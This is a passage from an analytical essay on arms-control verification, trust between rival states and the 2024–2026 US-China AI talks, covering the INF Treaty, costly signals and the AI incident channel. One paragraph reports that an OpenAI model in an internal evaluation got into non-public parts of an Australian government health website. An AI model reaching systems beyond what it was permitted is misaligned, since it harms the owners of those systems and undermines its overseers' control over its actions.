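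Adequate verification also has to leave time to respond. Finke cites estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If inspectors visited a region once a year, a government could build a centre in four months and train a model for three before they returned. Seven months' warning might be enough for a rival that had kept its own chips and staff ready, but it would be much less useful to one that had let them go.

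Some proposals would rely less on detection by having signatories jointly hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt the others' development by withholding its key. Finke assumes that no such system exists when the agreement begins, and that the main penalty for cheating is a damaged reputation. That penalty depends on convincing other governments that the cheating happened. In discussing when to relax a cap, Finke warns that evidence all signatories trust may be hard to produce even if the rule is clear.

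One reason is that the evidence can give away secrets. Another chapter of Krass's book, SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, describes how this happened with missile tests. Signals from a missile's test flight helped outsiders estimate its throw-weight, which SALT II limited, but also its accuracy, which the treaty did not limit. The treaty let each side encrypt the signals unless this impeded verification, but it did not clearly define what counted as impeding it. The Soviets encrypted more and more of the signals, and in 1984 Reagan accused them of a violation. The records of an AI training run could likewise show both how much computing a company used and how it built its model. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would want Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops. AI companies would probably also object to inspectors from a rival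 country.

Dodge and Hochberg's objection, that the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, is strongest against rules on how people use AI. Inspectors enforcing a compute cap would not need to know what a model was for. But the amount of compute is only a rough guide to danger, and a rule about dangerous abilities would be much harder to check. Finke finds the same trade-off in choosing conditions for relaxing a cap, since progress in safety is hard to measure unambiguously.

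If the alarm in the earlier example covered 500 data centres in an honest country, it would falsely flag about 50 of them in every round of checks. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent would still leave about five. The signatories would have to agree how many flagged sites inspectors could enter each year and what they could look at there, questions that the test-ban negotiators failed to settle in 1963.

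## Trust between adversaries

A government that admits a rival's inspectors to its missile factories or data centres risks revealing more than the agreement requires. Whether it accepts that risk depends partly on how much it trusts the rival. Researchers use the word "trust" in different ways and disagree about whether inspections replace trust or depend on it.

### Trust as an estimate and trust as a risk

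Andrew Kydd defines trust as a government's estimate of how likely it is that another government would rather return its cooperation than exploit it. In the assurance game described earlier, this is the probability that the rival is "normal", which had to be at least 2/3 before restraint made sense.

In *Trust or verification?*, Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016) define a leader as trusting a rival when he accepts being vulnerable to it because he expects it not to take advantage. He may be relying on the rival's good motives, which they call authenticity, or on its ability to deliver what it promises, which they call capacity and which even a sincere president may lack if he loses the vote in the Senate.

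A government can have a lot of trust by Kydd's definition and little by Wheeler's. For example, it may be 90 per cent sure that its rival is trustworthy but still refuse to disarm if betrayal would destroy it. A bankrupt government may disarm while expecting the worst because it cannot afford its weapons, and an outsider could mistake this for trust.

Wheeler (2008) takes a deeper objection to Kydd from the philosopher Martin Hollis. A purely self-interested actor will exploit its partner whenever it gains by doing so, so trusting someone must mean expecting them to pass up a gain at times. This objection makes no difference in the assurance game, because a normal government does better by cooperating anyway. It matters in the version where exploiting a restrained rival yields 5 instead of 3, since only a government willing to forgo the extra gain would then deserve trust.

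### Whether inspection replaces trust

John Kerry, the US secretary of state, defended the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran by saying that no sentence in it depended on "promises or trust". He treated inspection as a substitute for trust, as American governments had generally done during the Cold War. If he was right, governments that trust each other least should agree on the most inspection. Soviet officials took the opposite view, which also suited their government because it did not want inspectors. Roland Timerbaev of the Soviet foreign ministry wrote in 1983 that arms agreements had to rest on "a certain degree of mutual trust".

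Wheeler and colleagues see merit in Timerbaev's view, as does Alecsandru (2020) in *The Practices of Strategic Arms Control Negotiations*. They argue that a state will accept intrusive inspection only if it already has some trust in the other side. Alecsandru starts from what Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call the transparency-security trade-off. Inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that they expose its military weaknesses. How much a government is willing to reveal depends on what it thinks the other side would do with the information.

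Distrust makes a government more eager to inspect its rival but less willing to be inspected itself. In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration wanted very strict verification and reached no new arms control treaty with the Soviet Union. The most intrusive inspections of the Cold War came with the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, when relations were improving.

The idea that inspection substitutes for trust fits the Moscow Treaty of 2002 better. The United States and Russia agreed in that treaty to cut their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each. They were on unusually good terms, and the treaty had no inspection rules of its own. Perhaps inspection is most common when trust is moderate, since bitter enemies refuse to admit inspectors and friendly states see little need for them. But two treaties are weak evidence, and inspections under the 1991 strategic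 arms treaty were still under way in 2002, so the two governments gave up less inspection than it seems.

### How the 1987 missile treaty came about

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, which could reach any capital in Western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to station American cruise and Pershing II missiles there, and when the first ones arrived in 1983 the Soviet delegation walked out of the arms talks. It returned in March 1985, the month Gorbachev took power, and he made most of the concessions that followed.

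| Date | Gorbachev's step | What he gave up or risked |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Accepted on-site inspection of military activities in Europe, at a conference in Stockholm | Secrecy, against the wishes of the General Staff, the defence ministry and the KGB |
| February 1987 | Stopped making a deal on medium-range missiles depend on limits to SDI | A means of pressure on the American missile-defence programme |
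| June 1987 | Accepted inspections where the missiles were made and stored | Secrecy at military plants |
| July 1987 | Offered to scrap shorter-range missiles too, and those in Asia | Many more missiles than the United States would lose |

By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty and the United States 846.

Reagan matched few of these steps. At their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985, he and Gorbachev pledged not to seek military superiority. After that, according to Wheeler and colleagues, his administration's main contribution was not to exploit Soviet concessions. Abraham Sofaer, legal adviser to Secretary of State Shultz, later said the administration's rules included not trying to undermine the Soviet system, continuing arms talks despite quarrels over human rights or spying, and not gloating when the Soviets made concessions. A hostile administration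 might have behaved the same way to win more concessions, so this restraint was weak evidence of American motives. But it helped Gorbachev at home, where public humiliation would have strengthened his opponents.

Several things made inspection easier for Moscow to accept. The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 strengthened Gorbachev's belief that he had to break with old habits of secrecy and suspicion, and the Stockholm agreement set a precedent. A complete ban also made the inspectors' job simpler, since a single missile would prove a violation. Once Moscow accepted inspection in principle, Washington dropped its demand to search any suspicious site at short notice, partly because American intelligence agencies and arms manufacturers did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right. Under the final terms, each side stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants.

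Wheeler and colleagues argue that Gorbachev would not have taken these risks without coming to trust Reagan. They also accept that neither leader could have won over the doubters in his own government without strict inspections. The treaty supports both views of verification, because the inspections depended on trust between the leaders and made up for those doubters' lack of trust.

### Trust or economic weakness

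Greiner says in *The INF Treaty in Perspective* that the missiles would never have been withdrawn if Reagan and Gorbachev had not come to trust one another. Some direct evidence suggests that Gorbachev's attitude to Reagan changed. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev recalled that after the Reykjavik summit Gorbachev never again spoke about Reagan in his inner circle as he had before.

Other evidence fits less well with the view that trust in Reagan led Gorbachev to make concessions. In his memoirs, Gorbachev called a meeting with Shultz in April 1987 a milestone, but at the time he told the Politburo that Shultz had brought nothing new and was too close to the military-industrial complex. He also complained to Shultz of American "extortion". His concessions of June and July came after this meeting. Either his trust in Reagan survived his irritation with the administration, or something else also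 led him to make the concessions. It would be circular to infer his trust from the concessions and then use it to explain them.

Some scholars instead think the Soviet economy was in such trouble that any leader would have had to make concessions. Archie Brown, a historian of the Soviet Union, rejects this in Rorotoko's *The Cold War* (2026), calling it a "common and consequential misunderstanding" that Moscow had no option but to end the Cold War. Wheeler and colleagues argue that Gorbachev's closest rivals for the leadership in 1985, Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, would probably have taken a harder line. But they agree that Gorbachev could hardly have won support for his policies if the country had been richer.

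A purely economic explanation fits the timing poorly, because the Soviet economy was already stagnating in 1983, when the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. Economic pressure did grow in 1986, when the price of oil, a major Soviet export, collapsed. But scrapping medium-range missiles saved little money, and admitting inspectors saved none. A poor country can also respond to danger by keeping its weapons, as North Korea has. Economic weakness explains why Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race better than it explains why he thought it was safe to make concessions first.

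Some scholars reply that going first was safe anyway, since the Soviet Union still had thousands of strategic warheads, but Soviet commanders disagreed. Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, repeatedly accused the Soviet negotiator in Stockholm of "state treason" for favouring inspections. *Negotiating Primacy* argues that Washington sought an advantage in the later strategic arms talks. If so, Gorbachev's trust may have been misplaced.

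### Steps that a hostile state would avoid

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) argues that one state can reassure another through costly signals if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tested this theory on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, who played a two-round game for money. Players knew whether they were "benign" or "hostile", but knew only the odds that their partner was benign. The next table gives the second-round payoffs in units of 33 cents.

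| Outcome for a player | Benign player | Hostile player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 2 |
| The player exploits a cooperative partner | 2 | 3 |
| Neither cooperates | 1 | 1 |
| The partner exploits the player | 0 | 0 |

Yoder and Haynes multiplied the first-round payoffs by a number, α, which ranged from 0.2 to 2, so that the stakes in that round could be low or high. Suppose the chance that a partner is benign is one in three, and benign players cooperate in the second round only with someone who cooperated in the first. A hostile player who pretends to be benign gives up α points in the first round, whatever the partner does. In return, he has a one-in-three chance of exploiting a benign partner in the second round, which earns him 2 points more than mutual defection, so he gains 2/3 of a point on average. He therefore does better by pretending only if α is below 2/3.

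A benign player who cooperates at the start gains α against a benign partner and loses α against a hostile one, for an average loss of α/3. She also gains 2/3 on average in the second round, so cooperating is worth the risk if α is below 2. When α is between 2/3 and 2, only benign players should cooperate at first, and they should be able to recognise each other.

The players broadly followed this logic. Benign players accounted for fewer than 60 per cent of cooperative opening moves when the opening stakes were a fifth of the later ones, and nearly 85 per cent when they were double. But the experiment did not support Kydd's conclusion that well-meaning states can always find an opening step of the right size, however suspicious they are. At the lowest level of trust, benign pairs ended in conflict 60 to 80 per cent of the time even with intermediate stakes. Students playing for a dollar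 differ greatly from defence officials, but they had the advantage of knowing the exact odds and payoffs.

By Kydd's standard, Gorbachev's January 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons was a weak signal, because a government could propose it without giving anything up. Scrapping the SS-20s was a stronger signal, but a hostile Soviet leader might also have done it to get rid of American missiles that could hit Soviet territory within minutes. Accepting inspections is harder to attribute to a hostile leader, since inspections would have made it harder for a government planning to cheat to hide it.

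Some of the most persuasive signals were domestic reforms unrelated to weapons. In December 1986 Gorbachev released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile, and Shultz later wrote that this made an impression on some of Gorbachev's harshest sceptics. A distrustful government can reform at home more easily than it can disarm, because the benefits of reform depend less on how its rival responds.

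### Osgood's small steps

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction), a way for rivals to begin cooperating despite deep distrust. A government announces a series of small conciliatory steps, carries them out on schedule even if the rival does not respond at once, and invites the rival to do something similar. Each step should be easy to observe and too small to endanger the country, and the steps get bigger if the rival reciprocates. Larson likewise recommends either small agreements that test good faith at little risk or unilateral concessions that are part of a consistent policy.

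Repetition can make up for the weakness of each signal. Suppose a well-meaning government would take each step 90 per cent of the time and a hostile one 70 per cent, and an observer starts with a 20 per cent belief that the government is well-meaning. After one step, the observer should raise that figure only to 24 per cent. After five, it should be 47 per cent, if the steps are independent evidence.

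In August 1985, Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the halt several times. American officials dismissed the halt as propaganda, noting that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests, and the United States kept testing. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

### Why a costly step may not convince

The officials who dismissed the halt may have been reasoning soundly. Suppose two officials both put the chance that a rival is well-meaning at 20 per cent, and both think a well-meaning rival would make a certain concession 60 per cent of the time. One thinks a hostile rival would make it only 10 per cent of the time, so the concession raises his estimate that the rival is well-meaning to 60 per cent. The other thinks, perhaps correctly, that a hostile rival would make it 50 per cent of the time, to lull its enemies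 or because it has run out of money, so his estimate rises to only 23 per cent.

A policymaker's judgement of a rival is biased if he reaches it because he already dislikes the rival. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) argue in *The Price of Peace* that how costly a signal seems depends partly on who is looking at it, because people tend to accept information that fits their beliefs and dismiss what does not. According to Wheeler and colleagues, members of the first Reagan administration saw even Soviet compliance with treaties as a disguise for cheating.

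In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public, respondents took the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as evidence of deep hostility, but they did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. If officials react in the same way, one threatening move could undo a long series of the small conciliatory steps Osgood proposed.

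### Agreements that rested on a misunderstanding

Grynaviski (2014) argues in *Constructive Illusions* that governments often cooperate more easily when they misunderstand each other, whereas advice on reassuring a rival usually assumes that mutual understanding helps. The superpowers reached more than 150 agreements in the 1970s, in his view because each wrongly believed that they shared an understanding of what cooperation was for. If each had known what the other wanted, he argues, they would have chosen not to cooperate.

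One of Grynaviski's cases is the announcement of 20 May 1971 that broke a deadlock in the SALT talks. The two governments said they would work on a treaty limiting missile defences and, "together with" it, agree on some limits to offensive weapons. Kissinger told the American delegation that this meant negotiating both at the same time, and its leader, Gerard Smith, expected to switch between them every few weeks. The Russian text used the much weaker word "pri", and the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, concluded that missile defences would come first and that the offensive limits only had to be ready by the end. According to Grynaviski, Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, created this ambiguity by accident.

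Each government backed the announcement because it thought the wording gave it what it wanted, and both then found it hard to back out. Nixon had gone on prime-time television, and Kissinger had told him that the agreement would "break the back of this generation of Democratic leaders". Brezhnev had staked his authority on détente. A year later they signed the ABM Treaty, which lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

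This evidence supports a narrower claim than Grynaviski's. A misunderstanding about the order of the talks did little harm because the negotiators could sort it out before anyone signed. The evidence does not show that either government would have rejected the treaty itself if it had understood the other perfectly.

A misunderstanding is more dangerous when it remains in the final text of an agreement. At the Moscow summit of May 1972, Nixon and Brezhnev signed a declaration of basic principles. The text, published by the American Presidency Project, commits both countries to "always exercise restraint" and rejects attempts to gain "unilateral advantage", but defines neither phrase. Soviet leaders took the declaration as American recognition that they were now equals, while many Americans took it as a promise that Moscow would stop seeking gains in the Third World. American Foreign Relations'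 *Superpower Diplomacy* argues that the declaration hid conflicting interests and was bound to disappoint. When the Soviet Union armed its friends or intervened on their behalf in Angola, Ethiopia and Yemen, Americans began to doubt that it had ever signed in good faith.

Jackson (2020) puts more of the blame for détente's collapse on Washington in *Who Killed Détente?*, saying it refused to cooperate on an Arab-Israeli settlement. Arms control had halted by the end of the 1970s. The Wilson Center attributes this partly to the American idea that détente was indivisible, which tied arms talks to the rest of the US-Soviet relationship.

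Cooperation based on a false belief can last for years, but any event that exposes the false belief can threaten it. The side that feels cheated may then be more suspicious than it was at the start, as Khrushchev seems to have been after the confusion over inspections in 1962. Even so, Grynaviski's argument is a useful warning against trying to correct every misperception before signing, because doing so might prevent some worthwhile agreements.

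### Showing restraint in AI

A costly signal in AI would have to be an action that a government bent on dominance would be reluctant to take. Admitting a rival's inspectors to state data centres might qualify, since it would be risky for a government with a secret project, but speeches about safety do not. The United States could let China buy more advanced chips, although a suspicious Chinese official could attribute that to lobbying by chip companies. Either government could also pass strict laws for its own developers. Like Gorbachev's reforms, these might be worth having whatever the rival did.

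Destroying chips would be the closest AI equivalent to destroying missiles. A government that scrapped 100,000 chips costing $30,000 each would give up $3 billion of equipment, and inspectors could count the destroyed chips. They would also need to check the chips' age, because a government loses little by scrapping hardware it was about to replace.

Restraint is much harder to show with software than with missiles. Inspectors under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty could watch a missile blow up, and building another would have taken a factory. Deleting an AI model proves almost nothing, because an inspector who watches an engineer erase it cannot know whether there is another copy. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Pausing a training run is not much better as a signal, because the developer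 can save its progress and resume from the same point later.

Inspecting a model closely enough to rule out a dangerous ability could also reveal how to build such a model, just as training records could. If a government refrains from training a larger model, outsiders may conclude that it lacks the chips or the money, or that its companies see no profit in one.

Trust in an adversary's capacity, in Wheeler's sense, may be as hard to establish as trust in its motives. Gorbachev worried that Reagan, weakened by scandal and his party's loss of the Senate, might be unable to deliver further agreements. An American president who promised restraint in AI would be promising it largely on behalf of private companies, and Chinese officials would have to judge whether those companies would obey.

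## The American and Chinese talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments have talked about AI since 2024, with long breaks. By early December 2026 they had agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons, a regular dialogue, and an incident channel (a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents). They had not agreed to limit anything their companies build.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

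Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office. But when the two presidents met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments conceded little by this, since neither had proposed giving that decision to a machine, and they set up no way to verify compliance.

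Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that they had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published two days earlier, lists the meeting's results, including 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, but does not mention AI.

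The talks took four months to arrange. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American delegation, but that the dates, participants and agenda were still open. Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September, three days before Xi began a state visit to Washington. Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the talks left out American controls on chip exports and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that the Chinese commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue within the two countries' regular trade consultations. Diplomats and national-security officials had led the Geneva talks.

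By 26 September both governments had announced the dialogue and the incident channel. The Chinese list of results, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Three days later Trump and Xi met for an hour during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen.

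The next round of the AI dialogue was due in November. The governments had not announced a date as of 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and neither appears to have announced by 5 December that the round took place. Officials may be counting the Shenzhen meeting as that round. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the meeting would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They may instead have held the round privately, or not held it on time.

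### Washington's wording and Beijing's

The two governments published matching sentences in 2024. Since then their accounts have differed.

| Occasion | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No mention of AI in the fact sheet | Agreement to hold a government dialogue on AI |
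| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should take part in military decisions (Bessent, on television) | AI should always remain under human control (Xi) |

The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence". In September, the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use this name in place of "artificial intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But the Chinese list of results uses "AI" throughout, and Chinese officials still use that term. Xi may have accepted the new name out of courtesy, or the White House may have overstated what he accepted.

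Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything. A Chinese engineer who read the American phrase "SI incident" in that sense might not apply it to an ordinary model breaking into a hospital's computers. One meeting would be enough to clear this up, as it was in 1971 when the United States and the Soviet Union read "together with" and "pri" differently. The difference would matter more if the two sides first discovered it during an emergency.

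The governments also disagree about what the dialogue is for, and better translation would not help with that, because each seems to understand the other's position well. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026)). On 28 September a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. He replied that the United Nations should be the main channel, and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

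### What Bessent said about military decisions

The day after Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the agreement from the interview: that humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that nobody should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

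These versions would have different effects. Some warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could approve each shot. The first version would seem to forbid using them this way, while the other two probably would not. The last version would also allow a general to order an attack and then let the weapons choose their own targets.

The official Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not confirm any of them. It reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it attributes this to Xi alone and does not mention military decisions. Xi's remark is compatible with Bessent's account, since a leader who wants all AI under human control presumably wants the same for military AI. But only an American official has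 described an agreement this time, whereas both governments published the nuclear sentence in 2024.

Human involvement may also mean less than human control. In March, during the negotiations on autonomous weapons in Geneva, the American delegation had refused the term "human control". The term appears in Xi's wording but not in Bessent's. If the two presidents did agree on something in Shenzhen, it may have been less than either phrase suggests.

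### Trump's statements about AI risk

Chinese officials trying to work out what Washington wants have had many statements from Trump to interpret. By September he had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). When he agreed to the alert system that month, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports that Trump meant to leave regulation "exactly where it is" and regarded the Justice Department as the main guardrail. After Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)).

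A careful official in Beijing would learn little from these statements, because several explanations fit them. The president may have changed his mind, or he may have wanted something friendly to report from the trip. His party had lost control of Congress that month, which could have affected what he thought voters wanted to hear. The statements are also compatible with each other, because a president can approve of existing guardrails and refuse to add more.

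### When silence looks like an attack

Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The incident channel is most obviously designed for that, but in November the public statements still did not specify what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after a warning. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

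An accident of this kind happened in June 2026, when a model in an internal training and evaluation exercise at OpenAI got into parts of an Australian government health statistics website that were not open to the public. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally. If the website had belonged to the Chinese government, Chinese officials would have had to decide whether the company had lost control of its model or the US government had sent it.

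Suppose an American model breaks into a Chinese power company's computers, and Chinese officials initially think there is a 30 per cent chance that the American government ordered it and a 70 per cent chance that it was an accident. Suppose also that Washington would never warn China about an attack it had ordered. If the officials think Washington would report 90 per cent of accidents, hearing nothing should raise their estimate that the attack was ordered to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 81 per cent. If they think it would report only 40 per cent of accidents, the estimate should rise only to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6), or 42 per cent.

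The two sides may have different thresholds in mind for when to send a warning. Stan reports that Washington had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. American officials might therefore decide that a minor break-in did not qualify, while the Chinese expected to hear about every one. Hearing nothing, China would put the chance that the break-in was hostile at 81 per cent, when the correct figure was 42. Without a channel, nobody would have expected a warning, and the estimate would have stayed at 30. A badly defined channel can therefore make an accident look more hostile than no channel would.

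A government can also report only what it knows. American companies run the models, and Washington may hear about an accident days after the Chinese have noticed it. Even a precise threshold would need a rule about how quickly companies have to tell their own government.

It is also unclear who would answer the telephone. Treasury and trade officials have led the talks, the militaries are working on a separate memorandum, and private companies employ the engineers who could explain what a model had done. Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing models before release would also need people with technical knowledge on both sides.

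Still, earlier hotlines have also started out vague. The 1963 agreement that set up the link between Washington and Moscow provided for its use "in time of emergency" but did not define an emergency. Eight years later, in 1971, the two governments agreed on specific events that each would report, such as an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The AI channel was two months old in November 2026.

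### What each explanation predicts

Misperception could explain both sides' behaviour, but so could conflicting interests combined with domestic political pressure. The two explanations lead to different predictions.

| Feature of the talks | Expected if misperception is the main cause | Expected if interests or domestic politics are the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Doubt about the other side's sincerity holds up the talks until new evidence reduces it | Talks stop and start with changes of government, summits and trade deals |
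| Thin content | Both governments want firmer commitments, but each thinks the other would refuse | At least one government openly prefers not to make them |
| Unresolved thresholds | Officials have not noticed the gap, or think they already agree | Officials know about the gap, and at least one side wants to keep its freedom to stay silent |
| New chip controls just before Shenzhen | Washington does not foresee how Beijing will take them | Washington expects Beijing to object and goes ahead |

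Twenty-eight months passed between the talks in Geneva and those in New York, during which the United States held an election and changed president. The talks resumed as part of the trade consultations, shortly before a state visit. This is weak evidence that politics determined the timing, because the two governments meet so often that almost any date would fall close to a summit. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators suspected that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing the AI race. Beijing still sent a delegation, so this suspicion did not prevent the meeting, though it may have affected the mood.

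The thin content is easier to explain. Trump said he did not want more guardrails, Kratsios ruled out anything resembling global governance, and Beijing wanted the United Nations to take the lead. These positions are enough to explain why the two governments would settle for a dialogue, without a theory of misperception. Two other agreements between them also suggest an explanation based on interests.

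The Board of Trade that Trump and Xi set up in May offers a comparison with the AI talks. It covers $30 billion of goods in each direction. It held its first meeting on 13 November, and its working group on agriculture was due to meet soon afterwards. For *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) interviewed George Chen, a consultant, who thought farm trade was relatively easy compared with AI and chips, and that early results might build trust. If general distrust between the governments were what slowed the AI talks, it should have slowed the trade board too. The comparison is imperfect, since an official can believe a rival's promise to buy soybeans and still misjudge its plans for AI.

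In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no timetable. Governments have had eighty years to learn about nuclear weapons, yet this text is as thin as the one on AI. China has a clear reason for refusing three-way talks on reductions, since its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Ignorance of a new technology is therefore not necessary for a thin agreement, though it might still contribute to one.

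Misperception may still have kept the two governments from a modest agreement. Bessent wanted to exchange methods for testing models and to keep "human judgment firmly in command", while Xi wanted to keep AI under human control. Both might have preferred a short written commitment on these points to none. Showing that they missed an opportunity in Larson's sense would require evidence that each privately underestimated what the other would sign, and the public record contains none. A simpler possibility, consistent with that record, is that they have not got round to it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts valued the September agreements mainly for creating working groups that could stop disputes from escalating.

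The evidence is evenly balanced on whether officials deliberately left the threshold for a warning undefined. The gap was public knowledge by the end of September, so they can hardly have overlooked it. They also have reasons to leave it open, because a government that issues a warning reveals to its rival that a model has failed and perhaps what the model can do. Without a fixed duty to warn, a government can decide each time whether a warning is worth the embarrassment. But two months is a short time to settle a technical definition, and each side may assume that its own idea of a serious incident is the obvious one. The two sides may also have agreed on a definition and kept it secret, which would make sense if they did not want hackers to know which incidents fall below the threshold.

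### The chip controls

The chip controls are the clearest evidence for a conflict of interests. Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that American and Chinese interests "will not always coincide". Six days later his government tightened the controls. After the summit he said that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Neither his remarks nor the tightening suggests that Washington thought Beijing would be indifferent.

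Beijing also read the policy correctly. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators were predicting tighter American controls in the summer, and they were right. Xi then met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. He showed no sign that the new controls had shocked him.

The United States and China face a security dilemma even when each understands the other. Washington restricts chip exports to protect itself, which makes China less secure. China responds by building its own chip industry, which gives Washington another reason to worry. Better understanding would remove the problem only if one side is wrong about what the other would do with more computing power. The record doesn't show that the talks tested either side's belief about this.

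American politics may explain the timing. Bessent had publicly described differences between the Treasury and the Commerce Department over chip restrictions, although he later played them down. If the administration was under pressure over Nvidia, it had a reason to look strict about the company's chips that week, whatever it thought of China.

Washington could in principle offer to relax the controls in return for inspections or a clear duty to report incidents. So far it has kept the controls out of the AI talks, and Bessent's account suggests that the offer might achieve less than Americans expect. He said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they can buy under licence, while they tried to build their own. Beijing may be holding out for better chips or may have decided that it cannot rely on an American supplier, and in either case permission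 to buy the H200 is a small concession.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reports that they still have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, so they will have to divide their time between trade and AI. If they publish a definition of a reportable incident there while the chip controls remain in force, the conflict over chips cannot have been what stopped them from agreeing on one earlier. If they only repeat the September wording, both explanations will remain possible.

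## Proposals for negotiating better

Researchers have tested few of the proposals for better arms negotiations on real negotiators. Most of the evidence comes from forecasting contests, laboratory groups and a few historical cases. The proposals also address different problems, so a government needs some idea of what is going wrong before it picks one.

### Training, dissent and outside forecasts

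Two minutes of calibration training made the officials in Friedman's survey more accurate, and longer training has also improved forecasts. From 2011 to 2015 an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament on world politics. One team, the Good Judgment Project, gave some of its volunteers up to an hour of training, and their Brier scores were roughly 6 to 11 per cent better than those of untrained volunteers.

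Training in forecasting works best with quick feedback, which arms control rarely provides. An official who predicts that a rival will cheat within five years may have changed jobs before anyone knows whether she was right. She could practise on questions that will be answered sooner, such as whether the rival will attend the next round of talks. If she makes 60 such forecasts at 90 per cent confidence, 54 should come true, give or take two or three. If only 42 do, she is overconfident. But being well calibrated about meetings may not make her so about treaty violations.

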